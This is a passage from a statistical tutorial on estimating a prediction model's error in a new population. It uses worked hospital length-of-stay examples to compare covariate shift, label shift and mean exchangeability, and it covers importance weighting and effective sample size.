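Inclusion in the source may depend on the outcome itself. By Bayes' rule, when both populations contain a covariate pattern, conditional independence means that membership in the source doesn't depend on the outcome, given the covariates. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2023) use this equivalence in their work on sensitivity analysis to describe a violation as selection that depends on the outcome as well as the covariates. For example, suppose 30% of the older patients in a cohort die within a year, and researchers trace every survivor but only half of those who died. Of the older patients traced, 15 in every 85 died, or 18%. Weighting by age can't recover the 30%, because every traced older patient gets the same weight.

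The relationship between the covariates and the outcome can also change over time. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. If cough were the only covariate, a cough would be a stronger sign of pneumonia in January than in August. The lung cancer outcomes that Morrison and colleagues used date from the 2000s, so anyone who applies their estimate to people currently eligible for screening must assume that the risk of a lung cancer diagnosis, given the covariates, hasn't changed since then.

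Two places may also record the same outcome differently. Suppose the developers count a stay in nights, and the second hospital counts both the day of admission and the day of discharge. A stay from Monday to Wednesday is 2 in the first system and 3 in the second, so every outcome at the second hospital is one day longer. If the model's errors there would otherwise average zero, its MSE rises by 1, from 11.2 to 12.2. The hospital could define its target error by the developers' way of counting, but the result would not match its own records.

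Errors in recording the covariates are a separate problem because they distort the weights. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without outcomes commonly assume that only the covariate distribution has changed. It develops a method for cases where the population changes and data quality deteriorates at the same time.

### What data can check

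Investigators can partly check positivity by comparing covariates from the two samples and looking for kinds of target case with no similar source cases. Steingrimsson and colleagues (2023) call the condition testable in principle but hard to test with many covariates, since almost every exact combination is then rare. A group missing from the source sample may also still exist in the source population. If the source sample has no patients over 95, the hospital may refuse them, or the sample may have missed them by chance.

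The fitted membership model can hide such a gap. Logistic regression always gives a probability above zero, so it would assign the maternity patients some chance of belonging to the source even though the developers' hospital never admits any. A study's selection rules are often more useful for finding gaps. Trials publish their entry criteria, and Morrison and colleagues kept only the survey respondents who met the trial's criteria, which rules out gaps caused by those criteria.

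Conditional independence, by contrast, can't be checked with these data, because it compares outcomes in the two populations and the target sample has no outcomes. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gives the example of two populations with identical covariate distributions. An estimate based on covariates would show no change in performance, whatever the target's outcomes were. If the second hospital's patients had the same ages as the developers' patients but stayed twice as long, its file of ages would be the same. Collecting more covariates or more target records wouldn't help, because neither would reveal the outcomes.

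If a disease registry gives the share of the target population with the disease, investigators can compare it with the average source outcome, weighted in the same way as the losses. A large mismatch means that conditional independence has failed or that the weights are wrong. A match is weaker evidence that both are right, because errors in different groups can cancel. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses a known share of this kind to relax the conditional independence assumption.

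### Label shift, a rival assumption

Lipton and colleagues relate the two populations through a different assumption, *label shift*, in which the mix of outcomes changes but the distribution of the covariates given the outcome stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more people have pneumonia, but those who have it cough about as often as before.

Under label shift, the correct weight for each outcome is the share of the target with that outcome divided by the share of the source with it. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for every patient with a cough and for nobody else. In a source sample of 1,000, 200 patients have pneumonia, and 60% of them cough. Of the 800 without pneumonia, 10% cough. In the target, 40% of patients cough, compared with 20% in the source.

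| Source patients | Number | Is the model right? | Weight under covariate shift | Weight under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, cough | 120 | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| Pneumonia, no cough | 80 | No | 0.75 | 3 |
| No pneumonia, cough | 80 | No | 2 | 0.5 |
| No pneumonia, no cough | 720 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The covariate-shift weights are 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 for patients with a cough and 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 for those without. The label-shift weights require the share of target patients who have pneumonia, which nobody has observed, so Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's predictions. If q is that share, the model should flag 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) of the target. It flags 40%, so q is 0.6, and the weights are 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 for patients with pneumonia and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for those without. The calculation works only if the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates and every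 outcome in the target also occurs in the source.

The model is wrong for 16% of the source patients. The estimated target error is (80 × 0.75 + 80 × 2) / 1,000 = 22% under covariate shift and (80 × 3 + 80 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 28% under label shift. Both sets of weights reproduce the target's 400 coughing patients per 1,000, so we can't tell from the target sample which estimate is right.

Sometimes the target sample can rule out label shift. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) points out that, under label shift, the target's covariate distribution must be a mixture of the source's covariate distributions for each outcome. In the example, no mixture could make more than 60% of patients cough, so a target in which 70% coughed would rule out label shift. Covariate shift has no such limit, because it allows any change in the covariates that satisfies positivity.

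The choice between the two assumptions usually depends on what causes what. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, links covariate shift to prognosis, such as predicting survival from age, where the covariates come before the outcome and help to cause it. In diagnosis, the outcome often causes the covariates, as when pneumonia causes fever. A third factor can also cause both, as when smoking causes yellow fingers and lung cancer. If the proportion of smokers changes, neither assumption holds for a model that predicts cancer from yellow fingers.

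This reasoning implies that a prognostic model's ability to rank patients by risk should vary more between places than a diagnostic model's. Van Amsterdam also tested this implication on 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models and found this pattern. Only 11 of the models were diagnostic, however, so the evidence is limited.

Many models use both causes and effects of the outcome, such as age and symptoms when the outcome is a disease. Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025) argue in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* that neither covariate shift nor label shift fits this case, because symptoms don't cause the disease and the disease doesn't cause age. This is slightly too strong. Covariate shift still holds if only the age mix changes, and the disease is as common at each age as before and has the same symptoms. It fails when the disease also becomes more common among people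 of the same age. The paper's alternative assumes that the distribution of symptoms given both age and disease stays the same, and lets the joint distribution of age and disease change.

### Comparing the assumptions on one marker

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, compare these assumptions for a single yes/no marker, with numbers loosely based on the gene variant APOE ε4 and Alzheimer's disease. In their model, people develop the disease if they have a required cause and either the marker or an alternative cause. From the source population to the target, the marker rises from 25% to 30%, the required cause from 30% to 40% and the alternative cause from 15% to 20%, so the share of people with the disease rises from 10.9% to 17.6%. An analyst knows this share but not the causes behind it.

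| | Risk with the marker | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source, true | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Target, true | 40.0% | 8.0% |
| Target, if risk given the marker is stable (covariate shift) | 30.0% | 4.5% |
| Target, if the marker's frequency given the disease is stable (label shift) | 42.9% | 7.6% |
| Target, if the odds of all three factors rise by the same ratio | 38.2% | 7.7% |

Assuming covariate shift gives the worst result here, and the known share of people with the disease is enough to show that the assumption is wrong. With the marker present in 30% of the target, risks of 30.0% and 4.5% imply that 12.1% of people have the disease, but the known share is 17.6%. The last row uses the method proposed by Sadatsafavi and colleagues, which raises the odds of each factor by the same ratio until the share with the disease reaches 17.6%.

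They also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios and measured how much information about the marker and the disease each method lost. No method was best in every scenario. Covariate shift lost no information when only the marker's frequency varied. When all the causes tended to rise and fall together, label shift lost less than covariate shift, and the proposed method lost the least. The last result is unsurprising because the scenario closely matches the proposed method's assumption.

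Covariate shift fails in this example because the analyst has only one covariate. The three factors together determine who gets the disease, so conditional independence would hold exactly if investigators measured all of them in both populations. Real models fall between these two cases. QRISK3, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, uses up to 22 predictors, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues doubt that the remaining causes, such as environmental exposures and access to preventive care, are the same everywhere. Anyone estimating QRISK3's error in another country could add some of these causes to the weights without changing the score, if both samples record them.

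## Why is an equal average outcome not enough to transport the MSE?

Conditional independence is a demanding condition, because it covers the whole distribution of the outcome, including how much similar patients differ from one another and how often extreme outcomes occur. Researchers who carry the results of randomised trials over to other patients often assume something weaker, *mean exchangeability*:

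E[Y | X = x, S = 1] = E[Y | X = x, S = 0]

for every covariate pattern x that occurs in the target. Only the average outcome has to agree. If older patients stay 10 days on average at both hospitals, the condition holds for them, even if nearly all of them stay between 8 and 12 days at one hospital and anywhere from 1 to 30 at the other.

Mean exchangeability is tempting because it is enough for many purposes. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, want to know the average outcome that each treatment in a trial would produce among people outside the trial. They assume equal averages and note that this is weaker than assuming equal distributions. If we leave the treatments aside, the argument takes one line:

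E[Y | S = 0] = E[ E[Y | X, S = 0] | S = 0 ] = E[ E[Y | X, S = 1] | S = 0 ]

The first step averages the outcome within each covariate pattern, then averages those means over the target's distribution of patterns. The second step replaces the target's mean for each pattern with the source's. Neither step uses any other feature of the outcome's distribution.

Suppose that at both hospitals in the example, younger patients stay 4 days on average and older patients stay 10. The average stay is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 days for the developers' patients and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 days for the second hospital's. If we weight the developers' patients by 0.5 and 3 as before, their average stay is also 7.6 days, however widely individual stays vary around 4 and 10, and that average is all someone needs to plan the number of beds.

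Equal averages also let us carry a correctly specified model over to the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a model correctly specified if some choice of its parameters reproduces the true average outcome for every covariate pattern in the source. If the target has the same averages, the same parameters are correct there too, and Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that source data alone are then enough to estimate them. The model's MSE, however, does not carry over, even after we reweight the errors.

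### The two parts of a squared error

Write μ(X) for the true average outcome among cases with covariates X, and σ²(X) for their conditional variance, the average squared distance between their outcomes and μ(X). The error of a prediction splits into two pieces:

Y − g(X) = (Y − μ(X)) + (μ(X) − g(X))

The first piece is the distance between this patient and the average of similar patients. The second is the distance between that average and the prediction. Now square both sides and average over the patients with covariates X. The cross term is 2(μ(X) − g(X)) times the average of Y − μ(X), which is zero because μ(X) is the average of Y. What remains is

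expected squared error at X = σ²(X) + (μ(X) − g(X))²

A better model reduces only the second term, the squared gap, because g does not appear in the first. Even a model that predicted the true conditional average for everyone would have an MSE equal to the average conditional variance.

Suppose the hospital model predicts 5 days for younger patients and 8 for older ones. The true averages are 4 and 10, so the squared gaps are 1 and 4. The developers found MSEs of 4 and 16, so the conditional variances in the source are 3 and 12. Suppose the second hospital has the same average stays but twice the variance in each age group.

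| Age group | Squared gap | Source variance | Source MSE | Target variance | Target MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Older | 4 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 28 |

Mean exchangeability holds exactly, and the true target MSE is

0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 28 = 19.6

The weighted estimate uses the source's losses, so it is still 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 16 = 11.2, which is 8.4 too low. This corresponds to a typical error of 3.3 days, when the real one is 4.4 days.

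### The size and direction of the bias

The same split gives a general formula. With enough data and correct weights, the weighted estimate approaches the source's expected loss averaged over the target's covariates. The true target error averages the target's own expected loss over the same covariates. Subtract the second from the first and write each expected loss as a variance plus a squared gap. If the averages are equal, the squared gaps are equal too and drop out:

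weighted estimate − true target MSE = E[ σ₁²(X) − σ₀²(X) | S = 0 ]

Here σ₁² is the conditional variance in the source and σ₀² is the conditional variance in the target. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × (3 − 6) + 0.6 × (12 − 24) = −8.4. The estimate is too low when the target is noisier than the source and too high when it is less noisy. Differences in variance matter most for the kinds of case that are common in the target.

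The formula does not include the model g, so under mean exchangeability the estimate is wrong by the same amount for an excellent model and a poor one. The relative error is larger for the excellent model, because variance makes up more of its MSE. An analyst can estimate how much of the MSE is variance by modelling the average outcome in the source and measuring the scatter around it. For the hospital model, variance makes up 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.4 of the estimated 11.2, or 75%. The bias is the same size only because the variances happen to be twice as large in the target. In the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, noise contributed about 44.6 of the correctly specified model's target MSE of 45.8, or 97%.

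In Appendix C of their paper, Steingrimsson and colleagues plot outcomes from two populations around a single curve, which is the true average outcome for both. The source population's outcomes lie closer to the curve at every value of X. The researchers conclude that standardising to the target's covariates does not transport the MSE in this setting, and that inverse-odds estimators of the target MSE are biased. By the formula above, the estimate would be too low, because the source variance is lower at every value of X.

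The appendix has no numbers, but we can get some by altering the simulation. Suppose the source is unchanged, but the standard deviation of the target's noise is 1.5 times as large at every X. The noise then contributes 2.25 × 44.6, or about 100, to the target MSE. The right-form model's true MSE rises from 45.8 to about 102, but its weighted estimate still averages 45.8. The model still predicts the average outcome about as well as before.

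### Better weights and more data do not help

In the hospital example, the weights of 0.5 and 3 are exact, so a better membership model could not close the gap. With a hundred times as many patients from each hospital, a confidence interval would be about ten times narrower but still centre on 11.2, which would make the wrong value look more certain. Bootstrapping does not help either, because it measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample.

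Other estimators are wrong by the same amount. Morrison and colleagues describe one that uses no weights. It fits a model of the loss given the covariates in the source and averages the model's predictions over the target cases. In the example, a perfect loss model would predict 4 for younger patients and 16 for older ones, and the average would be 11.2. Their doubly robust estimator adds a weighted sum of the differences between observed and predicted source losses. That sum is zero on average when the loss model is right, so this estimator also gives 11.2. Double robustness protects against an error in either the loss model or the model used for the weights, but here both are correct and the assumption that links the populations is wrong.

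Ulichney and Coston saw a similar pattern in simulations. They compared four estimators, including their own doubly robust one, while increasing the difference between source and target in the outcome's distribution given the covariates. All four became increasingly biased, though theirs and one other did better than the remaining two throughout.

Comparing the weighted average outcome with a known average doesn't reveal the problem either. If the second hospital's annual report gives an average stay of 7.6 days, the weighted average stay in the developers' data matches it, but the MSE estimate is still off by 8.4.

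The standard deviation of the stays would reveal the problem, and under mean exchangeability it would even fix it. The overall variance of the outcome in a population is the average conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional averages. The conditional averages, 4 and 10, contribute 0.4 × (4 − 7.6)² + 0.6 × (10 − 7.6)² = 8.64 in the second hospital's age mix. The weighted source data therefore imply an overall variance of 8.4 + 8.64 = 17.04, a standard deviation of 4.1 days. The second hospital's real variance is 16.8 + 8.64 = 25.44, a standard deviation of 5.0 days. The shortfall in the variance is 8.4, exactly the shortfall in the MSE. When the averages agree,

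target MSE = weighted MSE + (outcome variance in the target − weighted outcome variance from the source)

and 11.2 + 25.44 − 17.04 = 19.6. A published standard deviation is useful here only if it describes the same kind of patients as the target sample and the hospital counts stays as the developers do. The correction also relies on equal averages, so it replaces conditional independence with a weaker assumption and one extra number.

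### How variances come to differ when averages agree

Among similar patients, outcomes can vary more in one population than in another because they are measured differently. Suppose a model predicts a patient's blood pressure at the next visit. The developers recorded the average of three readings, and the clinic that wants to use the model takes one. If the errors of separate readings are independent and each has a variance of 90, the average of three has an error variance of 30. The average outcome for any kind of patient is the same in both places, but the conditional variance is 60 higher at the clinic, and so is the model's MSE. If the clinic wants to predict the patient's underlying blood pressure, both MSEs are too high, the developers' by 30 and the clinic's by 90.

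Differences in how covariates are measured can also cause problems. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) warns that models may generalise across patient populations but not across measurement practices, such as how often and when a hospital takes readings. It recommends that tests at new hospitals consider both.

The other common cause is a covariate that nobody recorded. Call it U. The law of total variance splits the conditional variance given X into two parts:

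σ²(X) = E[ Var(Y | X, U) | X ] + Var( E[Y | X, U] | X )

The first part is the scatter in outcomes among patients who share both X and U. The second arises because patients with the same X differ in U and therefore in average outcome. If U varies more in the target, the second part is larger there.

Let U be frailty, with three levels. Suppose frailty has the same effect on length of stay at both hospitals, but more of the second hospital's patients are at the lowest or highest level.

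| | Robust | Middling | Frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the source | 1/12 | 10/12 | 1/12 |
| Share of patients in the target | 3/12 | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Average stay, younger patients | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Average stay, older patients | 4 | 10 | 16 |

The robust and frail patients balance each other, so the average stay is 4 days for younger patients and 10 for older ones in both populations. Suppose the variance among older patients of equal frailty is 6. In the source, a sixth of older patients are 6 days away from the average of 10, which adds 36 / 6 = 6 and brings the conditional variance to 12. In the target, half of older patients are 6 days away, which adds 36 / 2 = 18 and brings it to 24. For younger patients, whose variance at equal frailty is 1.5, the same calculation gives 3 in the source and 6 in the target. These are the variances in the running example, so a difference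 in frailty alone could have doubled them from source to target.

Patients of the same age and frailty have the same distribution of stays at both hospitals. So, as with living alone in the earlier example, adding frailty to the membership model would correct the estimate (to 19.6) if both hospitals recorded it.

If frail older patients in this example stayed 20 days instead of 16, the average stay of older patients would be 10.3 days in the source and 11 in the target, so mean exchangeability would fail too. An unmeasured covariate that changes the spread will usually also change the average, so exactly equal averages with unequal variances are probably less common than differences in both. The most natural exception is noisier measurement. The possibility of equal averages with unequal variances still matters, because an argument that the averages agree is not enough to justify trusting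 the MSE.

### Equal conditional loss

The proof that weighting works doesn't need the whole of conditional independence. It needs only *equal conditional loss*:

E[ L(Y, g(X)) | X = x, S = 1 ] = E[ L(Y, g(X)) | X = x, S = 0 ]

for every x that occurs in the target. Together with positivity, this is enough for the weighted source error to equal the target error. Conditional independence guarantees it for every model and every loss. For the squared loss, equal averages and equal conditional variances guarantee it for every model, because the expected squared error depends on nothing else about the outcome.

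Without a guarantee of that kind, equal conditional loss can hold for one model and fail for another. Suppose older patients stay 10 days on average in the source and 6 in the target, with a variance of 12 in both. The model predicts 8 days, which is 2 days from the average in both populations, so its MSE for older patients is 16 in both and the weighted estimate is correct by coincidence. Another model that predicts 10 days has an MSE of 12 in the source and 12 + 16 = 28 in the target.

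This makes equal conditional loss hard to defend directly. A doctor may have a view on whether similar patients stay about as long in the two towns, and perhaps on whether their stays vary as much, but few people could judge whether a particular model's squared errors have the same average in both. In practice, people will usually defend equal conditional loss with an argument about the outcome's distribution.

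Even this condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. If the variance at the second hospital were 6 for younger patients and 10 for older ones, the true target MSE would be 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 14 = 11.2, the same as the weighted estimate. This cancellation is unreliable because it depends on the mix of ages.

### Comparing two models

Some performance measures can be transported when only the average outcomes agree. If the measure is a constant plus a multiple of the outcome Y when the covariates and the prediction are held fixed, its expected value depends on Y only through the average, so mean exchangeability is enough. The squared error contains Y², whose expected value also depends on the variance of Y, so mean exchangeability is not enough for the MSE.

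The average error, Y − g(X), passes this test. The hospital model predicts 1 day too many for younger patients and 2 days too few for older ones. In the source, it therefore overestimates stays by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 days on average. At the second hospital, it underestimates them by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 days on average. The weighted estimate correctly gives this 0.8-day underestimate, whatever the variances are.

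The difference between two models' MSEs passes as well. If h is a second model, then

(Y − g(X))² − (Y − h(X))² = 2Y(h(X) − g(X)) + g(X)² − h(X)²

and the Y² has gone. Suppose h has squared gaps of 2 for younger patients and 1 for older ones. Its source MSEs are 3 + 2 = 5 and 12 + 1 = 13, and its MSEs at the noisier second hospital are 8 and 25.

| Quantity at the second hospital | Weighted estimate | True value |
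|---|---|---|
| MSE of the first model | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| MSE of the second model | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Difference between the two | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| R² of the first model | 0.34 | 0.23 |

The second model is better by 1.4 in both columns, because the same 8.4 is missing from both models' estimates. Weighting again changes which model looks better, since the first has the lower MSE on the developers' own patients (6.4 against 6.6). The percentage improvement does not transport, because the second model seems to cut the MSE by 12.5% but really cuts it by 7%. R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model accounts for, does not transport either, even though it divides the MSE by that variance. Equal averages are therefore enough for a hospital that wants the better of two models, but not for one that wants to know whether the better model is good enough.

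Dahabreh and colleagues show that, when a trial's results are extended to a target population, a condition even weaker than mean exchangeability identifies the difference between two treatments' average outcomes but not the average outcome under either one. If people outside the trial stay in hospital two days longer than similar people in it under both treatments, the two days cancel in the difference. The extra variance cancels in the same way when we subtract one model's MSE from another's.

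Fitting a model to minimise a weighted MSE is a series of such comparisons, so it also needs only equal averages. The weighted cross-validation that Sugiyama and colleagues proposed for choosing a model needs only equal averages too, if the loss is squared error. On average, every candidate's score is off by the same amount, so the best candidate still scores best. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, assume only equal averages and stress that this is weaker than the usual covariate shift assumption. They study how much worse a fitted model is than the best model available. When the true average is among the candidates, this excess is the average squared gap between the fitted model and the true average, which has no outcome-variance term.

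However, Lee and Ma also write the target MSE as equal to the weighted source MSE. Under their assumption, that equation holds only up to a constant, which is 8.4 in the hospital example. The constant is the same for every candidate, so their results about fitting still hold, but using the equation to estimate a model's error requires the stronger condition.

### Noise in methods that use several populations

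The same variance causes trouble when people train one model for several populations. A common approach chooses the model whose worst error across the populations is smallest. If one population is much noisier than the others, its error is always the worst, and the method fits that population at the expense of the rest. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes comparing regrets instead. A model's regret in a population is its error minus that of the best available model for that population, so the noise cancels. The paper constructs a case with two populations and two candidate models in which choosing by worst error gives a regret as high as 0.21 in one population, while choosing by worst regret gives at most 0.03. It also gives an example in which choosing by worst error is arguably better. According to the paper, this can happen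 when the best achievable models differ greatly between populations, perhaps because of overfitting.

The same extra variance term appears in *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024), which combines trials from several sites to predict who benefits from a treatment. According to the paper, a few noisy sites can dominate the result.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) looks for a model whose error is equal in all the populations, on the theory that such a model has captured a stable relationship. Its proof that the right model has equal errors assumes that the noise is also equal across populations. In the hospital example, a model that predicted the true averages of 4 and 10 would have MSEs of 3 and 12 at the first hospital and 6 and 24 at the second. Its errors would differ even though the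 relationship between age and average stay was the same at both hospitals.

### Yes/no outcomes

When the outcome is yes or no, coded 1 or 0, the whole problem disappears. Any loss then has only two possible values for a given prediction, and we can write it as

L(Y, g(X)) = L(0, g(X)) + Y × [ L(1, g(X)) − L(0, g(X)) ]

When Y is a yes/no outcome, the squared error at given covariates is a constant plus a multiple of Y, so equal conditional averages are enough to transport the MSE. Mean exchangeability and conditional independence are the same condition in this case, and the probability of a yes, p, also determines the conditional variance, p(1 − p).

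An equal average outcome is therefore enough for the Brier score. Suppose patients of a certain kind have a 0.3 chance of dying and the model predicts 0.2. The expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22. Now suppose that in the target population, half of these patients have a risk of 0.1 and half have a risk of 0.5. Their expected squared errors are 0.10 and 0.34, which again average 0.22 because the overall risk is still 0.3.

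This also simplifies the estimation. Morrison and colleagues needed only a model of the outcome's probability to model the Brier loss given the covariates. Ulichney and Coston did the same for the absolute loss, averaging the losses for a yes and a no, weighted by the probability of each.

For yes/no outcomes, the assumption requires only equal risks, but that does not make it more plausible, because risks often differ between places. The argument also does not extend to outcomes with three or more categories. If doctors grade an illness as 1, 2 or 3, the average grade is 2 if every patient has grade 2, but also if half have grade 1 and half have grade 3.

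### Absolute error

For outcomes such as days in hospital, matching the average and variance within each group of patients is enough to transport the MSE but not the mean absolute error. Suppose the model predicts 10 days for a group of patients. At one hospital, half of them stay 8 days and half stay 12. At another, three quarters stay 10 days, an eighth stay 6 and an eighth stay 14. Both hospitals have an average of 10 and a variance of 4, so the MSE is 4 at each. But the mean absolute error is 2 days at the first and 1 day at the second. It depends on the shape of the distribution, which the average and variance do not determine here.

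Comparisons between models can also go wrong. Another model that predicts 12 days for these patients has the same mean absolute error of 2 at the first hospital, so the two models are equally good there. At the second hospital, its mean absolute error is 2.5, while the original model's is 1. In general, an analyst who reports mean absolute errors for a numerical outcome needs conditional independence, or at least equal conditional loss for each model compared.

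### Why the AUC needs weights on pairs

The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. It applies to yes/no outcomes, so assuming mean exchangeability is enough, but the weights must apply to pairs of patients, because the target may differ from the source in how common each kind of pair is. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* therefore multiplies the inverse-odds weights of the two patients, adds up the products over the pairs that the model ranks correctly, and divides by the sum of the products over all pairs. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones die. The model correctly ranks 80% of pairs when both patients are younger, 60% when both are older, 90% when the older patient dies and the younger survives, and 50% in the reverse case. Pairs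 of older patients make up 7% of the pairs in the source. The weights are 3 × 3 = 9 for these pairs, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for pairs of younger patients and 1.5 for mixed pairs. Weighting raises the share of older pairs to 44% and lowers the AUC from 0.79 to 0.72. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance*, instead estimate the ROC curve in the target from the rates at which the model flags patients with and without the disease, and then take the area under it. Shi and colleagues do this on a grid of thresholds. Liu, Mao and Wang (2025), in *An Estimand-Focused Approach for AUC Generalization and Cross-Study Benchmarking*, complain that researchers rarely treat the AUC as a property of a specific population and recommend choosing the target population before estimating it.

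## What happens when few source cases resemble the target?

Even if conditional independence and positivity both hold, so that the weighted error is right on average, it can be far off in a single sample. When a few source cases represent much of the target, the estimate depends on how large the model's errors happened to be for those few.

### What a weighted sample is worth

The developers in the hospital example have 1,000 test patients, but the 200 older ones carry 60% of the weight. The usual measure of what this costs is the *effective sample size*:

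effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of cases when all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as the weight concentrates on a single case. Here 800 weights of 0.5 and 200 weights of 3 add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 200 + 1,800 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the number of cases.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) relates the effective sample size to the distance between the two populations. Importance sampling draws cases from one distribution and weights them to estimate averages under another, so its theory applies here when the weights are known. Let ρ be the average squared ideal weight in the source. The effective sample size is about N/ρ, and in the example ρ = 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. If the loss is between −1 and 1 and we divide by the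 sum of the weights, the mean squared error of the weighted estimate is at most 4ρ/N. Doubling ρ therefore doubles the number of source cases needed for the same guarantee.

The effective sample size ignores the losses, which also affect the precision. Suppose that stays are normally distributed, with the conditional variances of 3 and 12 from the previous section, and that the model's predictions are 1 and 2 days away from the true averages. The squared error then has a variance of 30 among younger patients and 480 among older ones. If we treat the weights as known,

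standard error = √(0.4² × 30/800 + 0.6² × 480/200) = 0.93

A random sample of 500 of the second hospital's own patients, with known stays, would give 0.82. The weighted sample is about as precise as a random sample of 385 such patients. The effective sample size overstates this precision because the patients with the largest weights also have the most variable squared errors.

### Twenty older patients

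Suppose the developers tested their model on 980 younger patients and only 20 older ones. The second hospital still has 400 younger and 600 older patients, so the weights are 400/980 = 0.41 and 600/20 = 30. The effective sample size falls to about 55, and the standard error rises to 2.9. An estimate of 11.2 would come with a 95% interval from about 5 to 17. The second hospital rejects any model with an MSE above 8, but in roughly one sample in eight the estimate would fall below 8 and the hospital would accept this model.

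Adding more younger patients to the test set hardly helps. Another 8,820 would raise the effective sample size only from 55.1 to 55.5, while adding 80 older patients would cut the standard error to 1.3.

### No older patients at all

Finally, suppose all 1,000 source patients are younger. Each gets a weight of 400/1,000 = 0.4, and the weighted losses add up to 1,600. Dividing by the 1,000 target patients gives an estimate of 1.6, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 400, gives 4. The true target MSE is still 11.2.

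The usual diagnostics look excellent. All the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the highest possible. The estimate of 4 has a standard error of only 0.17. The sample has no older patients, so bootstrapping can't draw any and would give a similar standard error.

People often use the estimated variance to decide whether a simulation has run for long enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, and that this size is the same however far apart the two distributions are. A small estimated variance may therefore just mean that the cases with huge weights haven't turned up yet.

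Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest instead using the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, with 0.01 as a possible limit. In our three samples this share is 0.003, 0.03 and 0.001, so the sample with 20 older patients exceeds the limit but the one with none does not. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample of the same type. The source cases are spread evenly over a huge number of kinds, and half the target cases are of just one of those kinds. A modest source sample will probably miss that kind, and its weights will then all be equal.

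An analyst who compared the covariates of the two samples would find 600 target cases with no similar source case. A quicker check is to compare the sum of the weights, here 400, with the number of target cases, here 1,000. With many covariates, the analyst can look for target cases whose fitted probability of belonging to the source is lower than that of any source case.

A gap like this can arise by chance even if positivity holds. If 0.2% of the developers' patients were older, 13.5% of samples of 1,000 would contain no older patients. With ideal weights, which would be 300 for each older patient, the estimate would still average 11.2 over many samples. But it would be about 1.6 in samples with no older patients and about 6.4 in samples with one, and these make up 41% of all samples. Samples with three or more older patients would give estimates that are much too high, which raises the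 average to 11.2.

### Capping and flattening the weights

Several remedies reduce the influence of the largest weights. Here is what they do in the sample with 20 older patients, where the true MSE is 11.2:

| Method | Weight of an older patient | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 30 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Cap of 10, divided by the number of target cases | 10 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
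| Cap of 10, divided by the sum of the weights | 10 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Square root of the weights, divided by their sum | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| No weights | 1 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

The standard error shrinks as the estimate moves away from the truth, so an analyst who picked the method with the smallest standard error would not weight at all.

Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't change the first row, because the full weights already add up to 1,000. It helps when the weights are too large or too small overall, but not when one case dominates. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) describes two normal distributions with the same spread and distant means. In most samples all the weights are tiny, so any estimated error is close to zero. Dividing by their sum corrects the overall scale, but the largest weight is still greater than the sum of the others.

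Capping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. The review *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) traces the method to work on truncated importance sampling. With a cap of 10, the 20 older patients count as 200 people instead of 600. The weighted losses add up to 980 × 0.41 × 4 + 20 × 10 × 16 ≈ 4,800. Dividing by the number of source cases gives an estimate of 4.8, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives 8.0. Both are too low because older patients have larger errors, and they would be too high if older patients were easier to predict. Cortes and colleagues warn that capping may not improve results. In this example, the best possible cap, about 21, would reduce the typical error of the estimate only from 2.9 to 2.7, and finding it would require knowing the older patients' true MSE.

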